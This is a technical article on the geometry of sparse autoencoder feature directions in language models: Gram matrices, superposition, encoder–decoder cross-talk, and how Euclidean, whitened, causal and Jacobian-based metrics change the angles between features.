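# The geometry of sparse autoencoder features: angles, inner products and spanned volume

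## Sparse autoencoders, feature directions and the Gram matrix

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical tense. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs through the computations inside it.

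Any two feature directions form an angle, and any group of them spans a volume. Both can be calculated from the directions' inner products, which are the entries of the Gram matrix. Researchers often use the angles as evidence about the features, mainly about whether two features duplicate or interfere with each other. How well the angles support these conclusions depends on what the directions are and how training produces them.

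### Activations as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At a given layer and token, the network's state is a list of d numbers called the activation, x. One can treat x as an arrow from the origin in d-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. In many SAE studies, x comes from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

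Describing x in terms of directions assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes up two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence for it may not generalize, since finding a linear feature in one model does not guarantee that another feature is linear or that the same feature is linear in another model.

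An SAE cannot show whether a network represents features as directions, because it returns directions either way. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that what they call the features learned by an SAE are always linear and not necessarily interpretable. Here, a latent is one learned unit of an SAE, and a feature is a property of the model's activations or behaviour. A feature may be captured by one latent, by several together, or by none.

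### Encoding and decoding

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write the two steps of a typical SAE as

z = σ(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The encoder matrix W has one column wᵢ for each latent. A latent's score is the inner product of wᵢ with x, plus a bias bᵢ. The nonlinear function σ sets most scores to zero, which leaves the code z, a list of p nonnegative numbers, one per latent. The latents with nonzero entries form the support of the code. The decoder multiplies each column dᵢ of the dictionary matrix D by zᵢ and adds up the results to get x̂, the approximation of x. (Without an index, d is the number of dimensions.) Many SAEs also subtract a fixed vector from x before encoding and add it back after decoding, which moves the origin but doesn't change the angles between the columns.

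Usually p is much larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went as far as 16 million latents for the activations of GPT-4. With so many columns the equation Dz = x puts d conditions on p unknowns, and in general a great many codes satisfy it. Most of them explain nothing, because nearly every latent takes part. Training therefore has to favour codes with few nonzero entries, and the older way to do so is a penalty on their sum. The SAE minimises

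‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₚ)

averaged over a large set of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error; the second is the L1 penalty, whose weight λ the researcher sets. The penalty has a side effect, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate with a single latent. Suppose the right value of z is 1 and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + z, which reaches its minimum at z = 1/2. The SAE has found the right direction and reports half the right amount. They call this shrinkage.

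Other designs control sparsity more directly. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents active per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking these rules by reconstruction alone. For instance, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU are mixed when the test is how well the language model still predicts text.

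### Why the columns have unit length

Reconstruction does not determine the length of a decoder column. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that dᵢzᵢ = (c·dᵢ)(zᵢ/c) for any positive number c, so doubling the column's length and halving the activation leaves x̂ unchanged. Under an L1 penalty, training could therefore shrink every activation and lengthen every column to match, and the penalty would fall towards zero without making any latent inactive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this in the usual way, by holding every column of D at length 1.

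*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, rescales the columns after each gradient step during training, while *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales them before each step. Either way, all the scale is in the code, so within one dictionary a larger zᵢ means a stronger use of direction dᵢ. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a coefficient of 1 need not be the same intervention on the model in two different dictionaries, since researchers may also have scaled the input activations differently.

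Some SAEs don't have unit-length decoder columns, because their architectures handle scale by other means. Anyone comparing directions should first rescale the columns to unit length, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) does with every decoder it analyses. Encoder columns can have any length.

### Inner products and the Gram matrix

The inner product of two vectors u and v, written uᵀv, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The length of u is ‖u‖ = √(uᵀu), and the angle θ between u and v satisfies

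cos θ = uᵀv / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For unit vectors, the inner product equals the cosine. The cosine between two decoder directions is their overlap. All of this assumes the ordinary Euclidean inner product, and choosing a different one can give different angles.

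Take three unit directions in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

For d₁ and d₂ the inner product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. For d₂ and d₃ it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The table of all such products is the Gram matrix G = DᵀD:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| d₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| d₃ | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are the squared lengths, which are all 1. The other entries give angles of about 37° between d₁ and d₂, 127° between d₁ and d₃, and 90° between d₂ and d₃. The table is symmetric because uᵀv = vᵀu.

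G also gives the length of any reconstruction, through the identity ‖x̂‖² = zᵀGz. With the code z = (2, 1, 0), the reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.8, 0.6), whose squared length is 7.84 + 0.36 = 8.2. The table gives the same number without the coordinates, as 2² + 1² = 5 for the two latents separately plus 2 × (2 × 1 × 0.8) = 3.2 for their overlap. If d₁ and d₂ were orthogonal, the squared length would be 5. The determinant of G determines the volume that the directions span. G does not record orientation, because rotating all three arrows together leaves every entry the same.

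The sign of an entry matters more here than in some other uses of cosines, because activations are nonnegative and a latent can only add nonnegative multiples of its direction. Two latents with overlap −1 lie on the same line but point in opposite directions, so neither can replace the other.

### More directions than dimensions

Only one pair in the example is orthogonal, and no three directions in a plane can all be orthogonal to one another. More generally, a dictionary with more than d columns in a d-dimensional space must contain pairs that are not orthogonal. To see why, suppose d nonzero vectors in the space are all orthogonal to one another. They form a basis, so any other vector v is a weighted sum of them. If v is also orthogonal to each of them, taking its inner product with each one shows that every weight is zero, so v is the zero vector.

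According to the standard account, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is rarely active, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other. For three equally common and equally important features in a plane, the optimal arrangement is an equilateral triangle, in which every pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5.

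A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to look for such features in a trained language model. The model had one layer, with 512 neurons at the site they studied. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, many of which people could interpret.

An SAE dictionary must contain overlapping directions whenever p is larger than d, and the researcher chooses p, so overlap does not by itself show that the network uses superposition. A dictionary of 4,096 directions for 512 neurons would contain overlapping pairs even if the network had no superposition at all. Even where superposition is real, the learned directions may not be the network's own. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that correlated or hierarchical features can support substantively different decompositions of the same activations.

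### What a latent detects and what it writes

Each latent has an encoder direction wᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder direction, together with the bias and σ, determines when the latent is active and how strongly. When the latent is active, it adds dᵢ, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. "Feature direction" means the decoder direction, and the Gram matrix above is computed only from decoder directions.

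Some autoencoders use one vector for both encoding and decoding ("tied" weights), which is simpler but can make latents fire when they shouldn't. In the plane example, suppose w₁ = d₁, with no bias and with a σ that only removes negative scores. An input that consists of d₂ alone then gives latent 1 a score of 0.8, so latent 1 fires even though only latent 2's direction is present. This is cross-talk, the change in one latent's encoder score caused by another latent's decoder direction. A bias of −0.8 would prevent this, but it would also cut latent 1's response to its own direction from 1 to 0.2. Tilting the encoder works better. With w₁ = (1, −4/3), the score is 1 on d₁ and exactly 0 on d₂. However, the tilted vector has a cosine of only 0.6 with d₁, and it increases the cross-talk from d₃, one unit of which now lowers latent 1's score by about 1.67 instead of 0.6.

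Bricken and colleagues found something similar in trained SAEs, where latents with closely related decoder directions, such as three that respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of encoding data as characters), had encoder vectors that pointed further apart. In a comment published with their paper, Neel Nanda described his own SAE on another one-layer model, where the median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, an angle of 60°. More than half of his latents fell into a cluster that almost never fired. Within this cluster the encoder vectors nearly coincided but the decoder vectors did not, so whether the latents count as copies depends on which vectors one compares.

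*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to read a feature's meaning from its decoder vector rather than its encoder vector. Sparsity requires most latents to be inactive on nearly all inputs. A latent whose encoder vector lay within, say, 40° of the average input would fire on almost every input, so the encoder vector has to lie farther from the average input even if the feature's own direction is close to it. The argument seems a little hasty, since a strongly negative bias could also keep such a latent inactive. Still, it fits the tilting that Bricken and colleagues observed.

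*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a decoder column that points in the correct direction while the matching encoder column almost never activates strongly enough for TopK to select the latent for that feature. A cosine search over decoder columns would count the feature as found, even though the latent would hardly ever fire for it.

Costa and Tolooshams describe the difference using two matrices. DᵀD is symmetric and contains the overlaps between decoder directions. WᵀD contains the amount by which each decoder direction changes each encoder score, and is not symmetric in general. If latent 1 uses the tilted encoder and latent 2 keeps w₂ = d₂, adding d₂ to the input does not change latent 1's score, but adding d₁ raises latent 2's score by 0.8, even though the overlap between d₁ and d₂ is 0.8 in both cases.

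### Redundancy and interaction

One use of this geometry is to check whether two latents are redundant, meaning that fewer latents could carry the same information. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, researchers do not often measure redundancy, and when they do, they use the cosine between decoder directions. This measure is attractive partly because it needs only the SAE's weights, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) observes, so there are no activations to collect or interventions to run. But a high cosine shows only that two latents write in similar directions, not that they respond to the same inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that these two kinds of similarity can vary independently even when the SAE reconstructs its inputs exactly.

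The other question is whether two latents interact, meaning that the presence of one changes what the other contributes or whether it fires at all. Overlap makes an interaction in the reconstruction possible, but it happens only when both latents are active. In the example in the plane, the overlap of 0.8 between d₁ and d₂ added 3.2 to the squared length of the reconstruction because the latents were active at strengths 2 and 1. If no input activated both, the overlap would not affect the length of any reconstruction.

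## How the choice of metric changes the angles

The overlap of 0.8 between d₁ and d₂ in the last example is a Euclidean cosine, which gives every axis of activation space the same weight. Other weightings are possible, and a metric specifies one. It is a positive definite matrix M (one for which uᵀMu is above zero for every nonzero u) that replaces the inner product uᵀv by uᵀMv. The cosine becomes

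cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

and the Gram matrix of a dictionary becomes DᵀMD. Setting M = I, the identity matrix, gives back the Euclidean versions. Studies of SAE features usually take M = I without comment, so it is worth asking how much depends on that.

### One function, many sets of angles

Suppose a layer produces the activation x and the next step of the network computes Bx for some weight matrix B. Pick any invertible d × d matrix A and change the network in two places. Multiply the activation by A, so that x′ = Ax, and multiply the weights that read it by the inverse, so that B′ = BA⁻¹. Then

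B′x′ = BA⁻¹Ax = Bx

and the network computes the same function as before. An SAE can follow the change. If x was approximately Dz, then Ax is approximately ADz, with the same code z. Each decoder direction dᵢ has turned into Adᵢ, and the new Gram matrix is

(AD)ᵀ(AD) = DᵀAᵀAD

This is the ordinary Euclidean Gram matrix in the new coordinates and the Gram matrix under the metric M = AᵀA in the old ones. Since every positive definite M has the form AᵀA for some A, choosing a metric amounts to choosing coordinates. Cain (2026) derives the same rule in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* and calls A a gauge transformation, the physics term for a change of description that changes nothing observable.

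Take two directions in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 1)/√2, d₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Under M = I their inner product is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Doubling the first coordinate with A = diag(2, 1) gives M = diag(4, 1). The inner product becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and each direction has squared length (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The cosine is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53°. Doubling the second coordinate instead gives M = diag(1, 4) and a cosine of −0.6, an angle of about 127°. The network's predictions are identical in all three cases.

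If two directions are orthogonal under M = I, Wielandt's inequality limits the absolute value of their cosine under a new metric M to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of M. With κ = 4 the limit is 0.6, so the example shows the worst case. Angles change little when κ is close to 1, but a large κ allows a pair to have almost any angle. For any d linearly independent directions, there is a metric that makes them all orthogonal.

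Some properties are the same under every metric. Two directions with a cosine of exactly 1 keep that cosine, because the linear map A sends a line to a line. Linearly dependent directions stay dependent, so a spanned volume of zero stays zero. A metric also has too few free entries to set every angle in a large dictionary independently. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, have d = 2,304 dimensions, so a metric on them contains about 2.7 million independent numbers, while a dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs.

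Cain applied the change of coordinates to two trained image classifiers. The first was a two-layer network for Digits, a small collection of handwritten numerals. Cain multiplied the hidden activations by a matrix and the final classifier's weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, and the largest change in any logit (the raw score for one possible answer) was about 0.000015, but the cosine between the hidden activations of two images changed by 0.13 on average. The second was a small convolutional network that classified the ten kinds of photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection with 68% accuracy. Its predictions also stayed the same, and the cosine changed by 0.05 on average.

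Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours by cosine, before and after. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists (the number of members they share divided by the number in either) averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten that share m members have a Jaccard overlap of m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, or a change of about 16%. Cain's estimate for Digits, that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, is therefore too high.

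The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, up to rounding. The size of the shift depends on the matrix Cain chose, so 0.13 and 0.05 do not measure how arbitrary the angles in these networks are. Both numbers are cosines between activations on different inputs. The same rule applies to feature directions, but Cain did not measure any.

### Where a network allows the change

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the principle behind this argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*: if a quantity changes when one rewrites the parameters without changing the function, it belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model. Every cosine would be arbitrary if all such rewritings were possible, but the architecture limits which ones are, and the limits differ across the network.

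An attention head compares tokens by computing a query q = W_Q x from one activation and a key k = W_K x from another and taking the inner product qᵀk. Multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by its transposed inverse Λ⁻ᵀ. Then

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

and the head works as before, whatever Λ is. Yao and colleagues conclude that no fixed inner product on queries, or on keys, can be a property of the model. Their proof uses Λ = cI, which multiplies the inner product of any two queries by c², so that only a product equal to zero everywhere stays the same. Cosines would survive this particular change, since they ignore a common scale. They don't survive Λ = diag(2, 1), which is just as permissible. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, a method called RoPE, and this rules out most choices of Λ. The choices that remain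 can still stretch some directions more than others, so the conclusion holds for these models too. An angle between two decoder directions of an SAE trained on queries or keys therefore depends on an accident of how the weights came out.

The query–key change takes place inside the head and leaves x unchanged, so, as Yao and colleagues note, it doesn't rule out any claim about angles in the residual stream. But some other change might act on the stream itself. For example, we could multiply the output of every component that writes to the stream by A, and the input of every component that reads from it by A⁻¹. In a transformer without normalisation, this leaves the model's output the same because the stream is a running sum, so the objection to cosines applies in full.

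Most current language models do normalise, however. LLaMA-2 and Gemma 2 divide x by its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, before passing it to a component, and ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. After the change of coordinates, the network would divide by ‖Ax‖/√d instead, and applying A⁻¹ cannot undo this change unless ‖Ax‖ is the same multiple of ‖x‖ for every x. Only rotations and reflections, possibly times a constant, have that property, and they preserve every Euclidean cosine. The objection that the cosine between two residual-stream directions is arbitrary therefore does not apply to such a model. The cosine might still be uninformative, because a well-defined angle can have little to do with meaning or with the model's output. A researcher can always measure with another M if that works better.

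Yao and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of object that a computer stores in the same way, as d numbers. A displacement is something one adds to an activation, and under the change of coordinates it becomes Av. A probe is something whose inner product with the activation gives a reading. It has to become A⁻ᵀw, or the reading would change. Decoder directions are displacements and encoder directions are probes, so

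(A⁻ᵀW)ᵀ(AD) = WᵀA⁻¹AD = WᵀD

A change of coordinates therefore changes the overlaps in DᵀD but not the cross-talk between latents, which is given by WᵀD. The cosine between a latent's own encoder and decoder vectors depends on the metric, because it divides their inner product by both lengths. Neel Nanda found a median cosine of 0.5 under the Euclidean metric.

### The metric in the reconstruction loss

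A standard SAE introduces its own metric through the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². If we apply A to the activations, replace the decoder D with AD and adjust the encoder to match, the codes stay the same but the error vector becomes A(x − x̂). Yao and colleagues point out that this preserves the length of every possible error only if AᵀA = I.

Suppose a researcher rewrites the network and trains a new SAE on Ax. In the original coordinates, its squared error is (x − x̂)ᵀM(x − x̂) with M = AᵀA. For A = diag(2, 1), an error along the first axis counts four times as much as an equal error along the second, so latents that describe the first axis now reduce the loss by more. The new dictionary therefore need not equal AD. Measuring an existing dictionary with a new M changes the angles but not the directions, while training under a new M can change the directions too.

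M = I is the natural starting point for a dictionary trained with the usual loss, because that loss measures reconstruction error in this metric. It is also the metric used in the earlier example, where an overlap of 0.8 lengthened the reconstruction. However, a metric that suits the SAE's loss may not suit the language model.

The language model's own training may also favour Euclidean geometry. The training loss depends on the final activation and the tokens' output vectors only through their inner products, so a change of coordinates that preserves those products leaves the loss unchanged. The steps of gradient descent, however, do depend on the coordinates. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analysed this in a simplified model of next-token prediction, where a few hidden yes-or-no concepts lie behind both the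 context and the next token. They showed that gradient descent can favour the Euclidean inner product, under which independent concepts end up almost at right angles. This would explain why Euclidean cosines in language models often make sense even though the loss does not single them out. The theory covers only final activations and output vectors in a simplified training problem, so it offers only indirect support for Euclidean angles in a middle layer, where researchers train most SAEs.

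### Whitening

Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Whitening removes the difference. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) gives new activations whose covariance is the identity. Euclidean cosines in these coordinates equal cosines in the old ones under the metric

M = Σ⁻¹

Cain describes whitening as one way of fixing the coordinates by convention. (Cain defines Σ as the average of xxᵀ, without subtracting the mean. The two definitions agree only when the mean activation is zero.)

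Suppose the activations have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then M = diag(1/4, 1), and the cosine between d₁ and d₂ is (1/4 − 1)/(1/4 + 1) = −0.6. The two directions have the same sign on the first axis and opposite signs on the second. The cosine is negative because M gives more weight to the second axis, where the activations vary less.

Whitening answers the objection from reparameterisation completely. If x becomes Ax, then Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and

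(Adᵢ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Adⱼ) = dᵢᵀΣ⁻¹dⱼ

so every whitened cosine is the same before and after. What it costs is a dependence on data. Two researchers who collect activations from different texts will get different angles for the same dictionary. Whitening also magnifies the directions in which activations hardly vary, and some of these may hold little besides noise.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a metric from meaning. They consider the last step of a language model, which turns a context into a vector λ and gives each token y in the vocabulary a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)), where γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. The vector λ is the last layer's output for the last token, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood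 Estimation* (2025) calls the "context embedding". In SAE terms, λ is an activation.

Here, a concept is something one can change in the output while keeping the rest fixed, such as male to female ("king" to "queen") or English to French ("king" to "roi"). If the unembedding vectors in every such word pair for a concept W differ by a positive multiple of the same vector γ̄_W, that vector is the concept's unembedding representation. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Sex and language are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English to French and English to Russian are not, because a word can't change to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

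To find such a product directly, one would need representations of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues get round this with an assumption about the vocabulary. If one draws a token uniformly at random and learns that it is French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they obtain

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. They tested it on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. Differences between matched words lined up with their concept's direction much better than differences between random words did, except for one concept (thing to part). Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed groups that made sense, with the verb concepts overlapping one another and the language pairs doing the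 same. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters while German capitalises all nouns.

### The same product for decoder directions

For an SAE dictionary, M should be Cov(γ), because decoder directions are in activation space, as λ is. The Cov(γ)⁻¹ in this formula is the metric for unembedding vectors.

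The reason is the same pairing as for displacements and probes. To leave every λᵀγ(y) unchanged, a transformation that sends γ to Aγ has to send λ to A⁻ᵀλ. Park and colleagues state the two together, and Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds on the same pair. Choose A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which makes the Euclidean product of the transformed unembedding vectors equal to the causal one. The matching activations are Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ, and their Euclidean product is

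(Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ)ᵀ(Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ′) = λᵀ Cov(γ) λ′

The paper itself allows two checks. For interventions, Park and colleagues convert an unembedding representation into a direction that one can add to an activation, λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. Substituting this for two concepts W and Z gives

λ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

so the covariance in activation space and the inverse covariance in unembedding space agree on the angle between W and Z. Their assumption about random tokens gives the same result even faster. It requires λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ to be uncorrelated when γ is a random unembedding vector, and the covariance of those two numbers is λ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ̄_Z.

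Using the wrong matrix can distort the angle more than applying no correction. Let Cov(γ) = diag(4, 1), and let two separable concepts have the activation directions (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their inner product under Cov(γ) is 4 − 4 = 0, as it should be for separable concepts. Their Euclidean cosine is −0.6. Under the inverse, diag(1/4, 1), their cosine is −3.75/4.25, or about −0.88, so they appear even more opposed.

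Part of the confusion may arise because researchers use "whitening" for both metrics. For unembedding vectors γ, whitening and the causal inner product give the same metric, since both use Cov(γ)⁻¹. For activations, whitening uses the inverse covariance of the activations, while the causal inner product uses Cov(γ), the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

The conversion λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W also has experimental support. When Park and colleagues added the male-to-female direction to LLaMA-2's final activation, the logit of "queen" rose relative to that of "king", while the logit of "King" relative to "king" did not change. After "Long live the", a large enough addition made "queen" the most likely next word. Park and colleagues leave extending the causal inner product to intermediate layers for future work. Applying Cov(γ) to an SAE from a middle layer therefore assumes that directions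 there play roughly the same role as they would in the final layer.

### Orthogonality that whitening creates

Near-orthogonality between separable concepts is good evidence for the causal inner product only if unrelated or opposed concepts look different. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and of a successor on concept hierarchies, argues that they don't. It repeats the successor's analysis of animal categories with other words. Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have clearly negative values. Five categories made of random objects ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") produced the same pattern, and so did unembedding vectors from an untrained matrix.

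In the critique's simple case, the vocabulary has no more tokens than the model has dimensions, and the token vectors are linearly independent. Whitening can then make all of them exactly orthogonal, whatever the tokens mean. Real vocabularies are far larger, so the result holds only approximately at best, and it holds partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The critique seems right about the near-zero values, but it has less force against the overlaps that remain after whitening.

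*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between European languages in three language models (Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B). Because whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, as the paper acknowledges, it examines which pairs of contrasts overlap. In Qwen3-4B, most contrasts without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions followed known relationships between languages. This pattern is better evidence than near-orthogonality alone, since random categories would not be expected to overlap along the lines of language families. The test is not clean, though. Two contrasts that share a language overlap partly by arithmetic, since both differences contain vectors for that language, and some of the larger overlaps involved languages that the model represents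 poorly.

The metric also affects what an SAE learns. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE in which each general latent has its own small SAE for more specific latents. They trained it on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2-2B for the 186,032 tokens left after removing rare and meaningless ones. When they multiplied the vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance before training, the SAE learned latents that people could name, such as a general latent that responded to words for "king". Without this step, they report, the latents were completely different and had no coherent meaning.

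The contrast is striking, but the researchers picked the examples and judged them by eye, without a score. The comparison also uses unembedding vectors, for which ordinary whitening and the causal inner product coincide, so it cannot separate their effects. For their main experiments, on residual-stream activations from layer 20, Muchane and colleagues only scaled each activation to unit length and kept the Euclidean loss. Those SAEs also learned interpretable latents, so interpretable latents do not always require whitening.

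### Metrics from the model's output

Another way to compare two directions is by what they do to the output. Let W_U be the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the logits are W_U x, and adding dᵢ to the last activation changes them by W_U dᵢ. The inner product of two such changes is

(W_U dᵢ)ᵀ(W_U dⱼ) = dᵢᵀ W_UᵀW_U dⱼ

so M = W_UᵀW_U, the Gram matrix of the columns of W_U, measures how similarly two directions move the logits.

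This metric is a close relative of the causal one. If the vocabulary has n tokens and the mean unembedding vector is μ, then

W_UᵀW_U = n(Cov(γ) + μμᵀ)

The extra term μμᵀ measures how far a direction raises or lowers all logits together. Such a shift doesn't affect the model's predictions, because softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on differences between logits. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, two directions might change the logits by (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11). The cosine between these changes is 298/302, or about 0.99, so the directions are nearly identical under the raw metric. Subtracting the average change of 10 from each leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine of −1 matches the directions' opposite effects on the probabilities.

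After centring, W_UᵀW_U equals n·Cov(γ), so it gives the same cosines as Cov(γ). Under the causal inner product, the cosine between two directions in activation space is therefore the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes they cause. Every token has equal weight in that correlation, however rare it is, so removing tokens changes the metric. Muchane and colleagues, for example, removed about 70,000 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary before computing a covariance.

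For an SAE in a middle layer, W_U alone is not enough, since the later layers transform whatever the SAE adds. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation x, the matrix whose entries state how fast each logit changes as each coordinate of x changes. A small step εdᵢ then changes the logits by about εJdᵢ, and comparing such changes gives

M = JᵀJ

At the last layer, without normalisation, J equals W_U, and the earlier correction for common shifts still applies. JᵀJ may also fail to be positive definite, because a direction that has no effect on the logits has zero length under it, and its angle with any other direction is undefined. At the last layer of a model with root-mean-square normalisation, x itself is such a direction, since making x longer does not change its normalised form. (Cain also discusses a matrix JᵀJ, but there J is the derivative of an activation with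 respect to the network's weights, so the matrix measures changes to the weights, not feature directions.)

| Metric for decoder directions | M | When two directions are orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | I | The products of their coordinates sum to zero |
| Whitened | Cov(x)⁻¹ | They are at right angles once activations vary equally in all directions |
| Causal | Cov(γ) | Their logit changes at the last layer are uncorrelated across the vocabulary |
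| Unembedding Gram matrix | W_UᵀW_U | Their logit changes at the last layer have inner product zero |
| Output Jacobian | JᵀJ | Their small-step effects on the logits have inner product zero |

Every metric in the table except the Euclidean one gives the same cosines after any change of coordinates, because M changes along with D. Requiring invariance therefore rules out at most the Euclidean metric, and doesn't rule out even that one in a residual stream with normalisation. Researchers have to choose among the remaining metrics based on what they want to use the angle for. Cov(x)⁻¹ relates directions to how activations vary on a body of text, and the last three metrics in the table relate them to the output.

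JᵀJ looks like the best choice for questions about a middle layer's effect on the output, but J depends on the input, and so do the angles. Experiments on single latents suggest that the dependence is strong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 latents, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In each of many contexts where a given latent was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without that latent, and subtracted the logits. Using the original activation for the first run would have mixed the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. The result for each latent was a set of logit-change vectors, one per context.

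If J were the same everywhere, removing latent i at activation zᵢ would change the logits by −zᵢJdᵢ. All the points in its cloud would lie on one ray, at distances proportional to zᵢ. Hoang and colleagues found that clouds rarely have this shape. They compared latents tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, with latents active in tasks like copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule stated there. The clouds for the factual latents more often had a low-dimensional structure, but they typically spread over several directions. The clouds for the copying and rule-following latents were mostly diffuse, which fits their role, since the right output depends on what the prompt contains.

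The selection for facts left 1,167 to 7,715 latents per SAE with at least eight usable contexts, while each copying or rule-following task yielded only 4 to 78 candidates per SAE. All the results come from one layer of one model. Removing a latent is not a small step, so part of the spread may come from the limits of the linear approximation rather than from changes in J.

Even so, the results make it doubtful that one fixed matrix can summarise how directions in a middle layer affect the output. Averaging JᵀJ over many inputs gives a legitimate metric as long as every direction affects the output for at least one of them. But the inner product of dᵢ and dⱼ under this metric is the average of (Jdᵢ)ᵀ(Jdⱼ). It can be near zero because the two latents have unrelated effects on the logits for every input, or because they push the logits the same way for half the inputs and opposite ways for the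 rest.

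## Which angles to expect, and which are found

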